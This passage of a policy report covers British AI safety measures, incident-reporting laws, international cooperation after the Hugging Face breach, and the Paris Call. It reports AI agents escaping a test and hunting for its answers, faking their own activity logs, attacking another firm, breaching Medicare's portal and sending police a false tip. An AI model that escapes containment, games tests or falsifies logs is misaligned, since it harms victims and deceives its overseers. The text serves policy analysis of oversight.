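Narayan said that AISI would publish an initial view that afternoon of the areas where the government wanted progress on technical standards. He linked this to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A technical standard here would be an agreed method for, say, measuring how well a model's safeguards resist attack, so that results from London, Singapore and California could be compared. A list of areas is a much earlier step. It is not binding, and governments would still have to agree who writes the standards and whether developers must meet them.

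It could still be valuable to other middle powers. Few can test a frontier model, but once a standard exists, any of them could write it into a public contract or a law. The September signatories asked for common standards but didn't say who should draft them, and AISI is an obvious candidate.

Narayan also promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help with verification, meaning ways to check claims about how companies develop and run AI. The Cabinet Office said details of support would follow "in the coming months", but so far the work has no budget or lead organisation. Coleman and Lawrence had recommended something similar as a source of bargaining power.

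An AI Taskforce chaired by Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, sits above all this and reports directly to the prime minister. It may respond to a complaint in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee of MPs and peers found that many regulators deal with some harm from AI but that no single body coordinates them. The October measures alone involve three ministers, a department, a cyber agency and a testing institute.

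### Ten gaps

On 13 October, the day after the speech, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI safety. It first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about the safety concerns that had made them leave. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee promised to assess the Bill's proposed protections against this evidence.

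The committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as opposition criticism. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator. It said voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It listed ten gaps in British law and practice, and the October measures affect some of them more than others.

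| Gap the committee identified | What the October measures offer |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | A list of areas for technical standards |
| Statutory access to models | Access by agreement; possibly more under the new clause |
| Independent verification of safety claims | AISI's voluntary tests, and a promise to explore verification |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | No clear duty on developers |
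| Safety evidence before release | An appeal to companies |
| Mandatory incident reporting | The new clause, once regulations exist |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | None announced |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | None announced |
| Liability and redress | None announced |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An appeal to companies to listen to their scientists |

The committee published its list a month after ministers tabled their clause, but still counted statutory access and mandatory reporting as missing. If the clause were as sweeping as Smith fears, the committee would probably have given ministers more credit. It may read the clause more narrowly, or it may not count a power that nobody can use until the regulations are ready.

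A legal right to test models would have helped in September, when the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI and Britain could only negotiate. With a statute, Britain could have made testing a condition of selling the model there, and the companies could have cited the law to Washington as their reason for cooperating. They could also have launched late in Britain, or not at all. The right would help most with models whose developers badly want British customers.

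A power to stop AI systems has similar limits. Ministers could forbid a company to offer a model to people in Britain, but they couldn't switch off a server in Virginia, and the committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond Britain's jurisdiction. The Bill as introduced would let ministers direct regulated organisations to take specific steps when a cyber threat endangers national security. That might let them tell a hospital to disconnect an AI agent, which is much narrower than what the American government did in June, when it got two models taken offline everywhere with a single letter.

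Even a ban on sales would come too late for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released, so the committee treats their release separately. It notes that developers, particularly Chinese ones, are publishing more of these models, and that the models' low price will speed their spread through the economy. Narayan conceded in his speech that openly distributed models make it impossible for Britain to isolate itself. In response, he offered international work but no domestic safeguard.

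The most serious mismatch concerns what companies do with a model before release. By Narayan's account, every incident of the summer arose in testing or development. Requiring developers to prove a model safe before selling it would not have prevented any of them, because the models had already escaped containment during testing. Containment controls would have addressed the cause directly, but in October ministers offered none that clearly bind developers. The committee's witnesses from inside the companies can help expose such problems early, but the government offered them only encouragement too.

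To close the gaps, the committee suggests combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention, which it leaves mostly to later work. The general duty is the most interesting of these for a technology that changes quickly. British workplace safety law has worked this way since 1974, when employers became responsible for reducing risks as far as is reasonably practicable, including risks no regulator had listed. But a court would have to decide what is reasonable for a frontier model, and it would have few accepted practices to compare a developer's conduct with.

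Such a duty would also shift responsibility towards the companies that build the models. The human rights committee had found that large developers are far too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often know less about the risks and can do less to prevent them.

*Guardrails for growth* makes the committee's economic case. It cites estimates from the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, that AI could raise annual growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade, and argues that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. The estimates concern the gains from using AI. They don't show that regulation would increase adoption, and some of the Bill's critics expect regulation to reduce it.

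### Too much law or too little

The security industry's first reactions were mostly positive. Richard Wainwright of Okta, a company that manages digital identities, wanted the government to go further and consider including kill switches for rogue agents in the Bill. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cybersecurity products, welcomed the focus on incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation" that would make Britain less competitive. Muncaster's quotations from both firms suggest that they could gain customers from tighter rules on agents.

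Baker's practical objections are the strongest. She said the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the law defines an incident. Ministers have put off those questions. She also argued that reporting achieves little unless organisations monitor their agents while they are running, and gave the Medicare breach as her example. A company that keeps no record of its agents' actions could miss incidents and truthfully report that it had seen none.

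Smith mainly worries that new duties will delay British access to the best models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU figure is a better guide to how regulation might affect access. It is four percentage points higher, and the AI Act is only one of several European laws that could account for the difference. A difference of that size would matter to companies that need the newest model to find flaws in their software, but it is modest.

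Her complaint about scrutiny is harder to answer. Ministers introduced a new power over AI companies at the last substantive stage for amendments, and left its content to regulations that Parliament cannot rewrite. She expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it in either House. Ministers could reply that ordinary legislation is too slow for AI. This Bill has been in development for more than five years (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*), and the government rejected AI-specific reporting as recently as February.

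On 16 November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded that the Bill falls short of the security standards the country needs, and said that the government "appears complacent". It asked ministers to bring more organisations under the rules and to give regulators enough staff and money to enforce them, which is the point Narayan made about the mills.

The government normally has two months to respond to a Commons committee, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due by mid-January 2027. MPs considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November and sent back changes of their own, which the Lords are due to consider on 7 December. A bill becomes law only when both Houses have agreed on the same text, and it can pass between them several times. Even if the Bill becomes law, no AI developer will have to report an incident under the new clause until ministers have consulted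 the industry and written the rules.

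## How could countries share reports of AI incidents?

The leaders who signed the September statement want governments to share reports of serious AI incidents, and Britain is preparing a law to collect them. But governments can share only the reports they receive, and the laws of 2026 have a poor record of getting incidents reported. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no case of AI agents breaking out of a test has clearly met the reporting threshold in an American state law. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), Zaheed Kara of the Centre for the Governance of AI found that the public had learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the firms their agents broke into.

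### From detection to lessons

An incident has to be detected before anyone can report it. AI incidents can be harder to notice than plane crashes, because an AI agent can enter the wrong computer and leave without anyone noticing. In July one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The later steps in reporting depend on good records of what agents do.

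Deciding whether to report the event then requires a threshold. Most laws base it on the harm done. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a wider definition that includes near misses, and found that as of July 2025 there was no consensus on what counted as an AI "incident". Without a legal threshold, each company decides which events to report to governments.

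A reporting deadline matters because the victim may still be exposed. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Medicare's statistics portal, it took a month to tell the Australian government, and then it emailed a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The company plainly had no deadline, and it seems to have had no designated recipient either. A useful recipient has staff who can judge a report and the authority to act on it. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body, also stresses getting timely, usable information to the right people.

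Reports also need to be protected from leaks, since a good one may describe an unfixed security flaw. If companies expect leaks, they will send as little as the law allows. An outside investigator must also be able to check the reports, because a company that investigates itself chooses which questions to ask.

The last step is to circulate the lessons from incident reports. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out, developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. OpenAI's report had improved detection at its competitors. A government office that collected reports without sharing their lessons would lose this benefit.

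### The rules so far

In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches also count.

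A code of practice defines "undue delay" in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists limits of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, and ten for a death, with 15 days as the longest period. Companies presumably get longer to report a death than a theft because it takes time to establish that a model contributed to a death, while a stolen model can go on doing damage.

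California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two are tampering with or stealing a model's parameters and losing control of a model, which count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

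A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. Members of the public can also file reports. Large developers that break the law risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

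New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. They cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition, so companies will have to report faster but not much more.

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts. Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. In October, after that disclosure, the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process. A day later, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber agency CISA published voluntary practices for developers that train and test advanced agents.

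Those practices contain the most useful definition so far. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and so compromises the limits its operator set. It counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go beyond voluntary practices. RadarFirst, a company that sells incident-management software, describes the bill as a shift towards concrete expectations for transparency, independent evaluation and serious-incident reporting. The bill would also override some state rules.

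| | Who reports | What triggers a report | How fast | To whom | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (in force) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Not required, though the Commission can investigate |
| California (in force) | Developers of frontier models | Injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a public-safety authority in an emergency | Not required |
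| New York (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | Not required |
| US federal (voluntary) | Developers training and testing advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | "Immediately", according to the task force | NIST, NSA and CISA | Not required; developers analyse the causes themselves |
| Britain (proposed) | Regulations will decide | AI cyber incidents, possibly near misses | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided, though the minister wants proper review |

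### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July Hugging Face revealed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions (a figure reported by KQED) in its systems within hours. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and seem to have been looking for the answers to it. About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

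OpenAI is based in California, but a state official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been hurt, which ruled out most of the law's definition. The clause on deception is a closer fit, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs during a test of hacking skill, which wasn't designed to bring out deception of the developer. But that clause also requires showing that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and the company is the first to judge whether it did. The Office of Emergency Services later said that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible as a general rule, since the state doesn't need a report of every stolen laptop, but it is hard to defend when hundreds of agents have escaped their developer's control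 and attacked another firm.

The gap was known when the law passed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the breach. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the California law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

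The EU did hear from OpenAI, but lawyers disagree about whether the company had to report. Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition of a reportable incident arguably excludes the case, because it caused none of the listed harms. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Either reading should worry European governments, since the next company may take legal advice and decide not to report. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, which led to the questions the Commission was still weighing in December. The office could press OpenAI for more information only because it had received a report.

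New York's law would have changed little, because its 72-hour deadline doesn't help if the event falls outside the law's definition. The breach fits the federal definition of a control incident almost perfectly, but the agencies published that definition three months too late, and companies are free to ignore it. Whether British law would cover the breach depends on regulations that ministers haven't written.

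None of these regimes required an independent investigation. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate on limited terms. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, so their report explained much more about the agents than about the company.

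Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the year's failures on faulty test environments and agrees with Narayan that established security practice would have prevented them. If so, regulators should be inspecting test environments. If the models would also have escaped a well-built environment, the problem is much harder. Evidence about OpenAI's safeguards would help decide which view is right, but the investigators had agreed not to look at it.

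American prosecutors are now also seeking some of that evidence. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes a letter of 3 August in which 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records, citing possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. Alabama and California then issued subpoenas. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that poor safeguards had led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). A lawsuit can force OpenAI to hand over documents it kept from METR. But it could take years, it is meant to establish who is at fault, and a settlement could keep most of the evidence private.

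### What GovAI would change

Kara makes seven recommendations for American states and the EU, and the Hugging Face case illustrates nearly all of them. Two would expand mandatory reporting by developers to cover near misses and what models do during training, testing and internal use. Under both rules, OpenAI might have had to report the irregular activity in May, well before the attack. OpenAI has since partly moved in this direction by asking California to require monitoring of new models while companies train and evaluate them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

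Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. This would be the most expensive of the seven to carry out, and probably the most valuable. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had already proposed a standing investigation agency for AI. Such an agency would set the terms of its own investigations, so a company couldn't limit one to 18 days.

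Its work would require better evidence. GovAI asks for more reliable "agent attribution", the ability to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Hugging Face could see that something automated had broken in, but Hugging Face might never have learned whose agents they were if OpenAI had stayed silent. GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve. More than two weeks after the breach became public, the attorneys general had to ask OpenAI to keep its records. By then, a less careful company could have deleted them on its normal schedule.

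The sixth proposal is to pilot "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. The last is to follow up on incidents. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, somebody would check that they had done it, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. European law doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely. California will publish a yearly report from 2027, but its figures will be anonymous and combined, so engineers at other companies would struggle to learn anything practical from them.

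### Open models and deployed agents

Frontier developers are best placed to report incidents while a model runs on their own servers, but they can't see how it is used once they publish its parameters. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy models. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June that freely available models, running on ordinary local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If such a worm escaped, the model's developer might learn of it later than most others.

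New York's law identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that this is the wrong measure for agents, because an agent's danger also depends on how independently it works, where it works and which tools it can use. A cheap model with access to a hospital's network may be more dangerous than an expensive one that only answers questions. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and developers had designed half of the downloaded agents to operate in unconstrained environments.

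The difficulty is finding someone to make responsible for reporting. A company that runs an agent for its customers can keep records and file a report, but a hobbyist with a downloaded model probably won't, and a criminal certainly won't. Reports about open models would have to come mostly from victims, hosting companies and security researchers, and no government can easily compel them to report. Matias and Zhang suggest making reports easier to file. California encourages developers to report incidents with less advanced models but doesn't require it.

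### A system between countries

Middle powers have many AI users but very few developers, so reports from users suit them better than reports from developers. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot based on user reports. Governments, businesses and other users would report serious failures and near misses, including events that fall below existing legal thresholds, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Interested countries would first agree on categories and on the details to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports, and decide only after a trial whether a wider arrangement would work. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports Wong's argument that lessons from serious incidents should not stay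 within one country or company.

The plan's great strength is that it needs no permission from Washington or OpenAI, but it relies on reports from users, who see only the effects of a failure. A hospital can report that an agent deleted its appointments, but the records that might explain why usually belong to the developer or the cloud company. Wong's pilot could establish that the same thing had happened in Singapore, Oslo and Nairobi, and the three governments could then ask the developer a much better question.

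To compare those three reports, the countries need a common definition of an incident, because at present they would not count the same events. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, this isn't a control incident under the American guidance, because somebody else directed the agent. Under the EU's rules, it could be a serious incident if it did enough harm. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk AI systems also uses the term "AI hazard" for an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission also recognises other international frameworks, chiefly the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Countries could keep their own legal definitions and still agree to record whether each event harmed anyone and whether the system crossed a limit that its operator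 had set.

Countries would also need a shared scale of severity, and the one used for nuclear power is a good model. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI with civil nuclear power and aviation as "security-critical", and models its plan for mandatory reporting on such industries. Since 1990 nuclear regulators have rated events on an international scale from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl was rated 7. Ratings are based on harm to people and the environment, but also on the state of the plant's barriers and layers of protection, so an event that hurts nobody can still reach level 3. A scale for AI could also cover both harm and safeguards. The Hugging Face breach would score low for harm and high for the failure of safeguards. It was not covered by California's law, which is based mostly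 on harm.

Countries should probably share urgent warnings separately from the lessons of an incident. A government whose systems are under attack needs a few facts within hours, while a full explanation may take months. In 1986 the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about Chernobyl, and Sweden learned of the disaster from radiation detectors at one of its own power stations. Within five months governments had agreed a convention that obliges countries to notify states that a nuclear accident could affect. In September 2026 the United States proposed a similar arrangement in talks with China, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). This could keep the two rivals from mistaking a runaway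 AI agent for an attack, but it wouldn't help other countries learn how to prevent such incidents.

The hardest rules to write concern who may see a report after its first recipient. California's law lets the state send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments, so the state has no obvious legal way to send the Australian government a report about harm in Australia. Britain's planned limits on sharing would likewise exclude Singapore and Kenya as recipients. Intelligence services require a country to get the supplying country's consent before passing on what it receives. A joint system for reporting AI incidents could apply that rule to technical details and send the general lesson to every member.

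A country affected by an AI incident needs more than the general lesson from it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Aviation rules go further than notification. Under international rules that date from 1951, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. Under similar rules for AI, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare breach, with American officials taking part. But while a plane's wreckage is in the country where it crashed, most of the evidence from an AI incident stays on the developer's servers, so Australia would need either OpenAI's cooperation or an agreement with Washington.

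Incident reporting may be easier to agree on than most AI rules. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, named it as possible common ground between countries that regulate AI differently (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). A country can report that an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems without first deciding whether to slow or license AI development.

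### Would companies stop looking?

A duty to report AI incidents gives companies a reason not to look hard for them. Most deadlines strengthen that incentive because they run from the date of discovery. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip within about two weeks of detecting it, which might have met California's 15-day limit had the law applied. But by then, more than two months had passed since the police received the tip.

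The most direct response is to require companies to monitor their agents, as OpenAI has requested. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, objected that smaller competitors may struggle to absorb the cost. Lawmakers could exempt small firms, as SB 53 does by requiring only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. They could also punish wilful blindness. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, proposes legal sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting. Reports from victims would also help, since a company takes a bigger risk by staying quiet if the people its agents harmed are likely to speak up.

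Honest companies have a different worry, which is that their reports could be used against them in court. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a prosecutor as to a safety engineer. OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face breach and let researchers in, and four months after the first disclosures it was facing a lawsuit from its home state. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit may make other companies less willing to report candidly.

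Legal protection for people who report incidents can be limited and still work, as it does in aviation. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar safe harbour for AI would cover a near miss that a developer reported promptly, but it wouldn't have protected OpenAI from any legal action by Hugging Face or California. This limit seems about right, since broader immunity would leave victims to bear the losses from incidents that others learn from.

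Security is a stronger objection to sharing reports abroad than to collecting them at home. Spies would want a database of unfixed flaws in the world's most capable AI systems, and each country that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. California exempts reports from its public-records law and tells officials to weigh trade secrets and security before passing them on. An international system could hold much less detail. Most members need to know only that an agent escaped, which kind of safeguard failed and whether a fix exists. The government that received the report can keep the technical details to itself until the developer has made repairs.

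Finally, agencies might receive more reports than they can read. Dempsey cites one count of tens of thousands of incidents at frontier developers. But a small staff could give every report a first reading. If an agency received 30,000 near-miss reports a year and each analyst sorted 30 a day, an analyst would get through 6,600 in 220 working days, so five analysts would be enough. NASA's aviation reporting system handles roughly 100,000 reports a year.

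Investigation is the main bottleneck. A team that needs three months for each case can finish only four a year, and few people outside AI companies have the skills to investigate. This is a reason to set a low threshold for reporting but a high one for sending in investigators, and to use the severity scale to choose between cases. Small countries also have a practical reason to cooperate, because ten governments could share a team that none of them could recruit alone.

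## What joint action has followed since September?

Between 22 September and early December 2026, the main joint steps were a UN Security Council meeting on AI two days after the September statement, a declaration called the Paris Call on 9 November, and a few agreements between small groups of countries. Shared incident reporting had the widest support of the ideas discussed at the Council meeting, but it is still mostly an idea. The most progress has been in membership, since Britain, France and Japan all signed in Paris after staying out in September. Neither the meeting nor the declaration created a legal duty, and the Paris signatories reduced the proposed international institution to a question about whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

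### The Security Council meeting

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The account describes AI governance as developing simultaneously through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow arrangement between the United States and China, and the UN's own new processes, where the first two might eventually meet.

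The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on every member state. In 2004, for example, it required all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and convened a ministerial briefing on AI for the 23rd. Britain had organised the Council's first meeting on AI in 2023, but the September briefing was the first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. This framing was sensible because the Council deals with threats to international peace and has no general role in regulating technology.

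Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made the most demanding proposal. He called for licensing of frontier AI, which would require developers to get official permission to go ahead (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report one, and international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design. He rejected the companies' argument that competition stops them from slowing down: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

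Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other about new vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can keep it safe. This resembles Bengio's licence but is weaker, because a licensing authority can refuse permission, while a company that judges its own evidence has an incentive to find it sufficient. Altman accepted that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more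 powerful* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called AI the top global security issue. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

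Governments could sign a ban on AI bioweapons more easily than any of Amodei's other proposals, but compliance would be among the hardest to check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any method. It has no inspectors, and talks on adding a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A new ban would have the same weakness unless governments also built the verification system Amodei wants.

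Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested requiring developers to share the full record of what their agents do. This would help investigators more than a common reporting form, because the record shows how an agent escaped as well as what it damaged. Companies would probably object that such records also reveal trade secrets and unfixed flaws.

The governments disagreed more than their guests did. France's foreign minister wanted countries to write common rules within the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary said people would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

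The Council normally takes no vote at a briefing, and this one created no binding obligations. Its main result is a public record of the heads of two leading American developers asking governments for common standards and incident reporting. Officials who negotiate with those companies can now quote those requests.

### Who signed in Paris

In September, Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries must "build the capacity to audit these models" instead of relying on a few private companies. He also said that France intended to compete to develop frontier AI, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, he gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers at the Élysée and by video. Altman, Amodei and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part. Alexander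 Stubb, whose office had published the September statement, joined by video, as Teige noted in *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026).

The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed the first six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, because Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined. The declaration is still open to others.

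Macron exaggerated when he wrote afterwards that everyone at the meeting had made commitments. Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Five of the nine governments had also signed in September. Fifteen of the September countries, including Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, did not join them, and neither did the European Commission. There is no public explanation, and some may not have been at the meeting. In total, 24 countries and the Commission have signed at least one of the two texts. They include eight of the ten founding members of the network of government testing institutes, up from five in September. Only South Korea and the United States have signed neither.

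Britain's signature is the most useful addition because of AISI. It also seems easier to explain than Britain's absence in September, because signing the Paris text carried less risk of offending Washington. The text doesn't demand mandatory testing, Bessent was at the talks, and the largest American signatories are companies that AISI already works with.

Unlike the September statement, the Paris Call has company signatories. The Dutch list has nine: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere, Hugging Face, and three smaller European developers, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes Japan's Sakana AI, which had disappeared from the Dutch list without explanation. Four research and advocacy groups also supported the text, including LawZero, Bengio's safety organisation.

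The company list looks less impressive than the one from the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define a level of risk it would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or release a model it couldn't keep below that level. The Paris signatories cite the Seoul commitments but don't repeat this promise.

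### What the Paris text changes

The Paris Call is longer and more technical than the September statement, with separate promises for governments and developers. It is stronger on what happens inside companies but weaker on testing and institutions.

| Subject | September statement | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nine countries and nine companies by 10 November |
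| Testing | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Training and internal use | Unclear, since the leaders don't define "deployment" | Developers must be able to shut models down here too |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Also covers warning signs that come before serious harm |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when models cross them | None |
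| New institution | Explore creating one | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |

The testing pledge is now much weaker. It no longer includes the word "mandatory" or requires testing before release. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets AISI test some of its models could keep this promise without changing anything.

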